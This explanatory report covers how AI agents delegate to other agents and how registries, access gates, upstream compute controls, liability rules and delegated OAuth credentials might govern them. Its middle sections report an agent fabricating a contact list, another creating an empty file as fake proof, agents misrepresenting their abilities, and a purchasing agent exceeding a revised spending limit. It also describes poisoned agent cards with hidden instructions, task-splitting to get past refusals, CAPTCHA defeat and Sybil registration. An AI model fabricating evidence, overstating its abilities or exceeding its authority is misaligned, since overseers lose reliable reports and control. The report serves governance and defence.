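# Governing AI agents that call other agents through registries, access gates and upstream controls

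## How agents call other agents and where rules can attach

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal by taking actions with tools or online services, with little human direction at each step. An agent can buy a flight, for example, instead of just suggesting one as a chatbot might. Agents also hand work to other agents, sometimes across several companies, so one person's request can set off a string of actions that nobody follows from end to end. Lawmakers have begun to propose agent registries and checks when an agent uses a service. Another approach is to regulate the chips, trained models and computers running those models that all agents need before they can act.

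### What an agent is

Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply to prompts. On its own, the model only produces text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, describes the loop that turns the model into an agent. The model plans a next step, the software around it carries out the step, the result goes back to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the task is done. The report calls the software that runs the loop the harness, and the extra software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. Both are ordinary code that anyone with access to a capable model can write or download.

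The same model can therefore run both a harmless chat window and an agent with a credit card. Reid and colleagues also count every running instance as a separate agent, because each has its own context (the text it works from) and behaves separately. By that count, a company with one agent product might have ten thousand agents running at noon and none at midnight. A law on "registering an agent" has to specify whether it means the product, the running copy or the company behind both. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, so the law also has to specify how much agency makes a system an agent.

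The developer trains the model behind an agent, the operator runs the agent, and the user gives it instructions. One company or several can fill these three roles. Microsoft, for instance, has put models that OpenAI developed into its own products.

### How one agent calls another

When an agent starts or calls another agent to do part of its task, the second agent is a sub-agent. A delegation chain is the full sequence or tree of agents that one task passes through.

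The simplest way for one agent to call another is through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to request something from another over a network. Companies sell much of their model access through APIs. An agent that can send web requests can prompt another model or a second copy of the model it runs on. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could also train or program a new agent. The company that receives a prompt sees another request on a customer's account, which may contain no sign that software wrote it.

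Protocols, or shared formats, make these calls easier to build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. The user's application, or host, opens a separate connection to each server, and each server offers a tool or data source, such as a calendar or a flight search. Under a design rule on the project's architecture page, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the July version, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the project's main software kits. The protocol is plainly in wide use, though downloads are a poor count of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Under the July version, every request carries the calling software's name ("my-app" in the project's sample) and version. These identify a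 program, but tying the request to an account takes a separate authorisation step.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers exchanges between agents. An operator publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. A calling agent reads the card and sends a message, and the remote agent can open a task with its own ID. The task moves through states such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed until the remote agent returns its output, called an "artifact". Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, sums up what the caller gets as "a card, a task ID, and the states it passes through". The protocol deliberately does not give the caller the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, on the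 ground that it protects companies' intellectual property and security.

The two protocols can overlap. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that one system may offer both interfaces, and that a simple agent skill can appear as an MCP tool. A program that calls a tool may therefore be delegating to another agent without any sign of it.

An agent can also start helpers inside its own operator's system, including copies of itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent sends a task message to a sub-agent, which doesn't see the earlier conversation and returns only a summary. According to Anthropic's manual page *Create custom subagents*, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents down to a fifth level, and a variant called a fork inherits the entire conversation so far. In Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, one main agent directs up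 to 300 sub-agents at once, and each reports only its key conclusions.

It is less clear how much of this happens between companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and describes live uses, including a Huawei phone assistant that hands jobs to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare, apart from coding agents that start workers. These accounts can both be right, since backing a standard requires little commitment from a company and the Foundation has an interest in showing adoption. Chains inside one operator's system are already common in programming, but chains across four companies, like the one that follows, seem to be at an early stage.

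### One trip, six agents

Suppose a user asks a trip agent to book four days in Lisbon for under 900 euros. The trip agent calls a flight agent, a payment agent and a research agent, and each of the four has a different operator. The research agent starts two sub-agents, one to compare hotels and one to check entry rules, so the request now involves six agents and four operators.

The user sees the request, any confirmation prompts and the final itinerary. The trip agent's operator can read everything its own agent sends and receives, although Chan and colleagues note that an operator may choose not to store it for privacy reasons. All the operator has from the research agent is a card, a task number and a list of hotels. It can't learn from the basic A2A exchange that two more agents did the work, or which models they used.

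The research agent's operator can log both sub-agents in full. Claude Code, for example, displays the whole tree of sub-agents and saves a transcript of each. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking, but that warning now applies mainly to outsiders. The operator knows less about where the request came from and may have no idea who the traveller is. The hotel sub-agent has even less information, perhaps only a one-line request for three rooms near the river at under 120 euros a night.

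At the end of the chain, the hotel's website receives a handful of page requests. As Chan and colleagues observe, a service provider knows only about its own part of the exchange, so the hotel may be unable to tell this sub-agent from any other program unless the sub-agent carries identification. The bank is better informed, since the payment protocol Jones and Blount describe works alongside A2A and carries verifiable proof that someone authorised the purchase. The branch of the chain that moves money may therefore leave a much clearer trail than the branch that gathers information.

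Each company that serves a model handles the prompts and replies that pass through its own machines. If the four operators buy from four different suppliers, each supplier has one part of the trip. If they all buy from the same supplier, it has every part, but as the business of four separate customers, with nothing linking the parts.

Control also depends mainly on which organisational boundary a link crosses, according to Reid and colleagues. The research company can inspect and stop its own two sub-agents. The trip agent's operator can control the flight agent only through a contract or a platform's terms. There may be no agreement between the hotel sub-agent and the hotel's website.

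### The layers at which a rule could attach

Each of the six agents also depends on its own supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) traces that chain from the developer of a model, through the company that adapts it on cloud computers, to the user, and concludes that no single actor in it has a complete picture of how the system works. With four operators, there may be four such chains in parallel. A rule could attach at seven layers, from the hardware at the top to the place where an action takes effect at the bottom.

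| Layer | Its part in the trip | What a rule there could require |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Supplies the processors that every model runs on | Report large sales, refuse certain buyers |
| Data centre or cloud | Rents out computers with those chips | Identify customers, record very large jobs |
| Model developer | Trained the models behind the six agents | Test models before release, build in refusals |
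| Company serving the model | Answers each agent's requests to its model | Watch for misuse, close accounts |
| Agent operator | Runs the trip, flight, payment or research agent | Register, keep logs, answer for harm |
| Sub-agent | Compares hotels or checks entry rules | Carry an identifier and limited permissions |
| Website or bank | Takes the booking or moves the money | Ask who is calling, refuse unknown agents |

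Upstream, only a few developers can afford to train the most capable models, known as frontier models, whereas almost anyone can start a sub-agent. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that a rule on them reaches most users.

The layers are not always separate, and some can be absent. One company may train a model, serve it and operate agents on it. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines, needs no outside company to serve it. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the developer layer because a newcomer can gain some of a frontier model's abilities without paying for frontier training.

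The right layer for a rule depends partly on the harm it is meant to prevent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, argues that limits on reproducing sensitive training data work more reliably inside the model than in overlapping safeguards that each downstream company has to add. But it also argues that a developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once an operator connects the model to particular tools, so some risks have to be addressed during deployment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) focuses instead on what an agent has permission to do when it takes an action, which a rule on chips does not control. It adds that a single faulty handoff earlier in the chain can undermine that permission.

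### Registries, gates and upstream controls

A registry is a list of agents or their operators that a government, company or protocol keeps to find, identify or approve them. A2A does not prescribe a single global registry, and organisations can use a public catalogue, an internal one or none. Such a catalogue helps agents find each other, while a government registry would help officials find someone to hold accountable. Both need an agent identifier, which is a label or code that shows others which agent, or whose agent, they are dealing with. A delegated credential is a signed digital token that also shows who authorised the agent, for what and until when.

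A point-of-use gate is a check that a website, bank or other service makes when an agent tries to use it. For example, the hotel in Lisbon might turn away any program without a valid identifier. Gates and registries tend to depend on each other, because a gate that checks identity has to verify it against a record or with a trusted issuer, and a registry that no service checks helps only after something has gone wrong.

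Upstream controls apply to upstream inputs, the things that must exist before any agent can act, such as chips, a trained model or the computers that run it. One example is a know-your-customer check, which requires a provider to establish who its customer is before serving them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that cloud companies can do this more easily for training, where large customers commit to long jobs, than for running models, which involves many small automated requests. A cloud company's check needs no information about the trip, the sub-agents or the hotel, so it cannot distinguish a booking from a fraud.

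Many upstream rules measure compute, or computing power, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is what a developer uses to create a model, and inference compute is what is used each time the finished model runs. The EU's compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, is 10²⁵ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, which is why developers train on many thousands of chips at once. A single use of a model takes far less compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for each word fragment it reads or writes. If the models behind the trip each had 100 billion parameters and handled a million fragments between them, the trip would take about 2 ×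 10¹⁷ FLOP, and fifty million such trips would match one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari finds that existing compute thresholds do not address inference.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that registries and point-of-use gates fail on delegation chains. Even if a registry holds accurate details of the trip agent and a gate correctly identifies whichever agent arrives, neither shows that the hotel sub-agent is staying within what the user asked for. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, argues that vetting one agent places no constraint on the agent it delegates to, and that no protocol can prove which person authorised which action at the third or fourth step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains and doubts that a user can reasonably audit distant sub-agents. But it also proposes a remedy, requiring an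 agent either to take on full liability for everything downstream or to halt and request fresh authority from the person in charge. The claim could therefore mean that present registries and gates cannot follow a chain or, more strongly, that none could. Gaps in today's protocols are evidence only for the weaker reading.

The second claim is that upstream inputs are better targets. Every agent in a chain needs a model, and every model needs chips, so a rule on a few suppliers could reach sub-agents that appear on no list. Ansari accepts that cloud companies can serve as intermediaries for such rules, but describes several ways around them: open-weight models, compact models that run on consumer hardware, and heavy use of inference compute to get more from a model trained below the threshold. Even a control that reaches every agent may prevent little of the harm that registries and gates are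 meant to address if it cannot distinguish a hotel search from a theft. Supporting the claim requires evidence that rules on chips, training or running models reduce that harm without unacceptable damage to privacy or legitimate use.

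## Why registries and gates lose track of delegation chains

The case against registries and gates rests on several claims about agents. Nobody can say exactly what counts as one agent. Agents come and go too quickly to list, and each company in a delegation chain can follow only its own part. Harmless agents can combine into something harmful, and people with something to hide have the least reason to register. Some of these claims are stronger than others, and some apply only to a list of individual agents, not to a list of the companies that run them.

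### What counts as one agent

A registry entry helps a bank or an official only if the agent they encounter behaves like the one registered. Chan and colleagues point out that two agents built on the same underlying system can behave differently because they have different tools and prompts. Testing the system before release can't establish how a deployed agent will behave either, since whoever deploys it can retrain it on new examples, connect it to outside services or change the software that structures its calls. The flight agent from the Lisbon trip could run on the same model as an agent that sends scam emails. An entry for the model would cover both agents, but an entry for an exact configuration would go out of date whenever the operator edited even one line of the prompt.

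This seems more like a drafting problem than a fatal one, because the right unit depends on the purpose. Someone seeking compensation needs the name of a company, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to know which running copy acted. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend identifiers fine enough to separate otherwise identical copies in an organisation's logs. Chan and colleagues would attach a fuller "agent card" (not the A2A file of the same name) to the identifier. It could list test results for the underlying system, the tools and goals of the particular copy, the companies behind it, and whether a person or another agent launched it. But a card that names the agent's parent goes back only one step, and following the chain further would require the parent's card, then the grandparent's.

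### Agents that exist for seconds

A single request to a model can start a sub-agent, which may end as soon as it returns its answer. If an official had to approve the sub-agent that compares Lisbon hotels, the approval would come too late for the traveller to use the comparison. Reid and colleagues add that deterrents such as dismissal do not work on identities this short-lived. If an agent is not tied to a person or company, it can cheat in one transaction and appear under a new name in the next.

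Each sub-agent can also malfunction, come under attack or depart from what the user wanted. Chan and colleagues warn that stopping an agent may mean stopping its sub-agents as well. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. The remedies are ordinary software, such as a shutdown signal that passes from each agent to its sub-agents, a time limit on every agent and a cap on how many can run at once. None of them needs a public list, but only the organisation that runs the agents can apply them.

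Sub-agents' short lives are less of a problem for the three measures that Chan and colleagues assess for making agents visible. Software can attach an agent identifier automatically, for instance as a line at the top of each web request. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity and lets the operator pause it, for example if it is running a large number of sub-agents. Monitoring needs no stored record, but it catches only problems that software can recognise immediately. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation. They have to outlast the agents they describe, and investigators may need to join one agent's log to that of a later agent that continued its work. If the operator cooperates, all three measures can keep pace with sub-agents, which a registry that people apply to can't do.

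### Forty agents and a registry with 95% coverage

Suppose a user's agent calls three others, each of those calls three more, and each of those nine calls three again. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. Suppose also that a registry lists 95% of all agents, and that each agent's listing is independent of the others'. The chance that all 40 are listed is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. On average, two agents in each tree are missing. One more level of calls would bring the tree to 121 agents and cut the chance to 0.2%. The registry would have to list 99.74% of all agents to include the whole 40-agent tree nine times out of ten.

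The 13% figure reflects a demanding standard, though. An investigator tracing one action back to the user needs only the four agents on that branch, and a gate checking whether the agent in front of it is on the list needs only that agent.

| What the registry has to include | Number of agents | Chance at 95% coverage | Chance at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that arrives at a gate | 1 | 95% | 99% |
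| The branch from the user's agent to that one | 4 | 81% | 96% |
| The whole tree | 40 | 13% | 67% |

The weakest assumption here is that each agent is registered independently of the others. An operator that registers one of its agents will probably register the rest. If all 40 agents in each tree had the same operator, and it always registered either all of them or none, 95% of trees would be fully registered. The average number missing per tree would still be two, because one tree in 20 would be missing all 40. Dependence can also reduce the share of complete trees. If every tree included the same popular but unregistered helper, such as an agent that reads web pages, coverage could be 97.5% without a single complete tree. So when 95% of agents are registered, the share of complete trees could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

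If a registry lists operators instead of agents, the chance that it covers a whole chain depends on how many companies are involved, however many agents each one starts. If four companies run the 40 agents, as four ran the Lisbon trip, and each independently has a 95% chance of being registered, all four are registered 81% of the time. With ten companies the figure is 60%, and with 40 it is back to 13%. Chains today seem to stay mostly inside one operator's system, so registering operators removes much of the arithmetical objection for now.

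A list of operators records less than a list of agents. It shows whom to contact, but not which copy of an agent acted, on what instructions, or which other agents were working on the same task. Neither kind of list records the calls between agents. In a tree of 40 agents, 39 calls connect them, so even a registry with 100% coverage would give an investigator 40 names but no record of which agent called which.

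### Where one company's records stop

Those 39 calls leave traces in the records of whichever companies handled them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent, so it can log the whole chain, set permissions and shut everything down. A company can wrongly believe it is in this position. If it built its customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

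Under "federated governance", several organisations share an agreement and some infrastructure, such as a marketplace. Each can log its own agents, but an investigator can't join the logs unless the participants prepared for it. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared identity system, a log that reveals tampering, and a digital signature from each company on its own part of the record. A signature commits the company to the accuracy of its record but doesn't prove that the recorded actions took place.

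One of their examples shows how a chain can go wrong even when everyone has identification. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent spends several days negotiating with a seller's agent, the company's staff realise they meant $10,000 and lower the limit in their own system. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A gate that checked only the agent's identity would have allowed the purchase, but rechecking the agent's authority just before the deal closed would have caught the error.

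In open environments, agents interact without shared rules. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and no company has an incentive to identify agents it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown agent in these environments as potentially hostile. They based their tiers on a review of research and conversations with companies, not on a count of failures. The loss of control from one tier to the next follows fairly directly from who owns which systems, but how often it will cause serious harm is much less certain.

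### Harm from agents that are harmless singly

Even if a registry records every link, officials who approve agents one at a time could also miss dangers that arise from how agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that groups of agents fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The paper also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including private information, networks that spread errors, and feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other.

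Some of these harms can occur without any agent doing anything its maker would notice. A person can split a forbidden task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. In research that Hammond and colleagues cite, this worked far more often than using either model alone. They treat it as a simple sum of abilities and reserve "emergent" for capabilities or goals that a group has but none of its members do. They describe their discussion of emergence as speculative, and they knew of no case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

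The evidence from pricing is firmer, although it comes from simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. An official reviewing each program separately might have found nothing wrong, but a list of the stations using them would at least have suggested where to look.

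Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, raise the most far-reaching version of the worry. They propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. In their example of a financial report, one agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent combines the results. Cheap specialists make economic sense for many tasks, so such networks could grow without anyone setting out to build AGI. A better coordinating agent might then suddenly raise the whole network's abilities.

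With no single new model to test, people might not recognise the change at once. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve, and for stable, heavily used clusters of agents that call each other. A list of agents or operators doesn't show which agents call which. The hypothesis is a conjecture, and it rests partly on the weaknesses of individual models in 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes it less likely that groups will get there before a single model does. Either way, it remains hard to notice what a group can do, and not only for registries. A company that serves models to several of the agents would also receive requests that look harmless individually.

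### Operators with something to hide

The operators discussed so far have been willing to register. Chan and colleagues also consider agents that no company runs on the user's behalf. A user can run an open-weight model on rented or personal hardware, or assemble an agent from several companies' systems, none of which seems important enough on its own to justify monitoring. Someone with bad intentions could do this to avoid detection. They suggest that companies that rent out computers could look for very large deployments, and that websites or banks could turn away agents without identifiers.

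An agent can get around such a gate by using the ordinary web page as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for proof of human identity before high-risk actions, but warn that agents may forge or steal documents. CAPTCHAs are a weaker defence, and Reid and colleagues report that capable agents increasingly defeat them.

One person can also register many times, a trick known as a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. That is roughly 88 agents per person. There may be innocent reasons for running so many, but a reputation system that treated each agent as independent would be easy to rig.

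A registry can therefore cover most operators and still miss every fraudulent one. Suppose 950 of 1,000 operators register, giving 95% coverage, but none of the 10 fraudulent ones do. The registry still helps a bank find fraud, because fraudsters make up 10 of the 50 unregistered operators, or 20%, compared with 1% of all operators. A bank that checks an unregistered operator is 20 times as likely to find a fraudster as one that picks from all operators at random, though this puts 40 honest operators under extra suspicion. The advantage disappears if fraudsters can register under borrowed names, which would be easy if registration required only an email address.

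### One gate at the step that matters

A bank can refuse a payment without knowing about the 40 agents behind it. A company that makes DNA to order could also check the buyer's identity and the sequence ordered without seeing the whole delegation tree. These checks could be the same whether a person, one agent or a long chain placed the order. Chan and colleagues make the related suggestion that identifier requirements could be limited to fewer services, with priority for those involved in high-risk activities, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

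Payment networks already have a check of this kind. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. According to Reid and colleagues, the shop, its bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Calculations across the whole delegation tree hardly matter for harms that have to pass through a step like this, because one check at the end can be enough.

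Such checks work only if every supplier of the dangerous item runs them, because a determined buyer needs only one that doesn't. They also have to cover the action and the agent's current authority as well as its name, as the server purchase showed. Even then, a buyer could split an order among suppliers so that each part looks harmless. Some harms never involve a step that a gate could check. If a sub-agent on the Lisbon trip passes the traveller's passport number to a stranger's agent, no payment takes place, and the operator can't take the number back. Gates at a few critical steps therefore seem to work well against fraud and dangerous purchases but poorly against leaks and rising petrol prices.

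### Liability without a list

Another reply is to make operators pay for the harm their agents do and let them decide how to prevent it. An operator that expects to pay has a reason to vet the agents it calls and keep good records, whether or not those agents are in a government registry. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, takes a step in this direction by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

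Srinivasan, writing for a law journal's blog, argues that such laws assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. Suppose company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent, and their interaction causes harm. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but here an agent chose them while the task was running. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' actions requires a principal who authorised the action, and nobody authorised this particular combination. A court could treat all three companies as joint wrongdoers, but to divide the blame it would need a record of what passed between the agents, which most such systems don't keep.

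Even a full record may not settle who was at fault. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a workspace. Four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that no list existed. The agents took the file as proof that the list was real and spent four days searching for it, more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. One could blame o3 for the invention, Sonnet for the file, the others for persisting or the organisers for the shared workspace. Reid and colleagues argue that some cases have no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

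Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how well software can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They tested three automated methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, each annotated with the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. These figures come from models of early 2025, and *RecordRoute* (2026) cites more than a dozen other papers on tracing agent failures. Current tools may well do better, and a court can call on human experts. But Zhang and colleagues had the logs, while a claimant in a dispute between companies may have only one company's part of them.

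Lawmakers could avoid much of this by deciding in advance who pays. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. The full-liability option in *Intelligent AI Delegation* would work similarly. Under such a rule, the injured person would not have to work out which of 40 agents made the mistake. They would still have to find the company at the top of the delegation tree, and that company would need to have the money to pay and be within reach of a court.

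Liability therefore weakens the case for listing every agent, but agents still need to be identified. Srinivasan herself calls for a record of every handoff and a standard way to link each agent to its developer. Chan and colleagues propose that courts count an operator's use of identifiers and logs in its favour when deciding its liability. An operator would then have a reason to identify its agents even if no gate required it.

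### What honest operators gain

Many operators would want to know if one of their agents was misbehaving, and an identifier gives other people a way to tell them. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on its transactions to a card, and asks the operator to investigate or shut it down. Hammond and colleagues note that lasting identifiers also make reputation systems possible, much as seller ratings help strangers trade in online marketplaces. Both uses can work without complete coverage, though they work better as more operators join.

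Someone has to issue the identifiers. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit whose free, automatic certificates helped make secure connections common on the web. Agents have no equivalent, and Reid and colleagues say no single party has the standing or the funding model to create one.

Wide adoption would also have drawbacks. If useful services turned away agents without approved identifiers, people would face strong pressure to use a few approved companies, whose monitoring might be intrusive or whose agents might work badly in less common languages. Keeping records of what agents do also means recording much of what their users do. Chan and colleagues suggest exploring voluntary standards to learn where identification is worthwhile, but accept that these might reveal nothing about malicious use.

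## How technical registries and delegated credentials work

Engineers have already built several kinds of agent registry. Their specifications show what a registry can establish about an agent, and a government registry with similar entries would have the same limits. An entry can show who is responsible for the trip agent, but not whether a particular traveller asked it to buy a particular flight. Delegated credentials address that problem.

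### Five ways to list an agent

Under A2A, each operator publishes its own agent card. The MCP Registry is a central list of the MCP servers that supply agents with tools and data. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an organisation's agents their own accounts, like those employees have. The NANDA index (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI) stores a small signed pointer to each agent's details. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) describe AgentHub, a research prototype that attaches test evidence to each version of an agent.

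| Design | Who writes the entry | Who checks it | What it contains | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The operator | Callers, if the operator signed it | Skills, address, login method; the provider's name is optional | The operator removes the file |
| MCP Registry | The server's publisher | The registry checks control of a GitHub account or web domain | Name, location, set-up instructions | The publisher or a maintainer marks it "deleted" |
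| Entra Agent ID | Staff or software in the organisation | The organisation's administrators | Identity, creator, accountable sponsor, permissions | An administrator disables or deletes it |
| NANDA index | The agent's publisher; outside bodies sign some claims | Callers verify the signatures | A pointer to signed facts about abilities, audits and addresses | The credential expires or its issuer revokes it |
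| AgentHub | A person or program that publishes agents | Software checks the format; others can rerun the tests | Abilities, permissions, dependencies, test evidence | A "revoked" event joins a permanent log |

The designs are at different stages. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, and the Linux Foundation lists work on a common registry among its future plans. The MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and was still in preview in mid-2026. NANDA and AgentHub are younger. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes a first deployment of NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pautsch and colleagues planned to release AgentHub's full set of tools and tests in September 2026.

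Microsoft has changed its system most. In May 2026, while moving Entra Agent ID to general release, it closed the agent registry pages in Entra's administration site. In *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026), Microsoft made another product, Agent 365, the single catalogue. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned that agents would stop working unless administrators registered them again by 15 June. Microsoft can enforce this because it also runs the platform the agents depend on, whereas the operator of an A2A catalogue can't disable an agent on someone else's computer.

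### What the checks establish

An agent card's provider and signature fields are both optional, so a valid card can be unsigned and name no company. Ghumare describes two attacks that exploit callers' trust in cards. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that callers send their work to the wrong place, or can hide instructions in a card's description for the calling agent's model to read. A signature exposes a changed address, but the caller still has to decide whether to trust the signer. The card also describes only the agent that receives a call, so a hotel can't use it to learn who is calling.

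The MCP Registry checks names, so only someone who controls example.com can publish a server under that name, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. This stops a stranger from posing as a known company but not from buying a new domain. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* promises to remove malware and spam but lets servers with security vulnerabilities stay, and it advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry doesn't list servers on private networks.

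Entra comes closest to giving an injured customer what they would want to know, which is who is responsible for the agent. Each agent identity can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that administrators should be able to look up "who is responsible for this agent?" quickly. But the record mainly helps the organisation that keeps it. It is also easy to avoid. Microsoft warns that if a company blocks agent identities, its teams may run agents under ordinary software accounts instead, where they are hard to recognise as agents.

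None of these checks covers behaviour. NANDA lets an outside auditor sign a claim about an agent, but each caller has to decide which auditors to trust. AgentHub would link each claimed ability to a test that others can repeat on the same version of the agent. Asking the agent itself seems to be a poor substitute. Pautsch and colleagues tested a system that recommended one of eight agents with overlapping skills for each of 24 requests. When the system only searched the agents' cards, it ranked the right agent first 83% of the time. When it also interviewed the leading candidates, that figure fell to 74% and the average wait rose from 0.6 to 101 seconds, although the right agent appeared in the top three slightly more often. The test was tiny, but the researchers also noticed agents misrepresenting what they could do.

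In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) describe a registry in which other agents can find an agent only while it passes its tests. They tried this with six agents for personnel departments. Agents built on Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the minimum of 0.70, but 0.22 in longer conversations. A registry that tested only single questions would have listed them. The first round of testing also passed one agent with a correctness score of 0.80, although the stated minimum was 0.90. So a registry can hold evidence about behaviour, but a caller learns little from an entry marked "passed" without knowing which test the agent took and how strictly the threshold was applied.

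### Taking an entry down

Removing an agent's registry entry usually stops new callers from finding the agent but doesn't stop it from running. If an operator deletes the agent's card, a caller with a stored copy won't detect the deletion until it fetches the card again. The MCP Registry keeps the details of deleted servers readable so that marketplaces can remove them, and marketplaces are expected to collect updates about once an hour. Publishers had no standard way to mark their own entries as deprecated or deleted until Model Context Protocol contributors proposed a change in February 2026.

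NANDA aims to be much faster. Its credentials often last less than five minutes, and Singh and colleagues put the time to revoke one at under a second. Several of these researchers work on NANDA or a rival directory, and the figure describes the design, so it is weak evidence of how quickly callers would react in practice.

Entra is different because an agent uses its listed identity to log in. Disabling the identity can therefore cut off the agent's access as well as its listing. An administrator can also disable a blueprint, the template from which a company creates many agent identities. According to Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, disabling a shared blueprint everywhere can break related agents in other organisations. This is useful if the blueprint itself is dangerous, but if only one agent is, it can also disrupt safe agents.

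### A credential for the Lisbon trip

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building delegated credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards people use when they log in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. In the proposal, one token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and limits what the agent may do.

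For the Lisbon trip, the process could run as follows:

1. The traveller logs in to an identity provider, a company that manages accounts, and approves a grant. The trip agent may spend up to €900 on four days in Lisbon, until 18:00 today.
2. The provider writes these terms into a token, signs it with a secret key and sends it to the trip agent. Anyone with the provider's public key can check that nobody has altered the token. The token also specifies a key that belongs to the trip agent, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without that key.
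3. The trip agent wants the payment agent to buy a €380 flight. It exchanges its token for a narrower one that only the payment agent can use, for one payment to one airline. The provider refuses any request that goes beyond the original grant.
4. The payment agent presents the new token to the bank and proves that it holds the right key. The bank checks the provider's signature, the expiry time, the airline and the amount, and may ask whether the traveller has cancelled the grant.

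| | Trip agent's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The traveller | The traveller |
| Earlier agents | None | Trip agent |
| Permitted action | Book a trip to Lisbon | Pay one airline |
| Spending limit | €900 | €380 |
| Expires | 18:00 | 14:15 |

The second token still carries the trip agent's name, so the bank can trace the chain back to the traveller. But under RFC 8693, the internet standard for exchanging tokens, a service must base its decision on the token's main terms and the agent now using it. Earlier agents are listed for information only, so the history is more useful for investigations than for access decisions.

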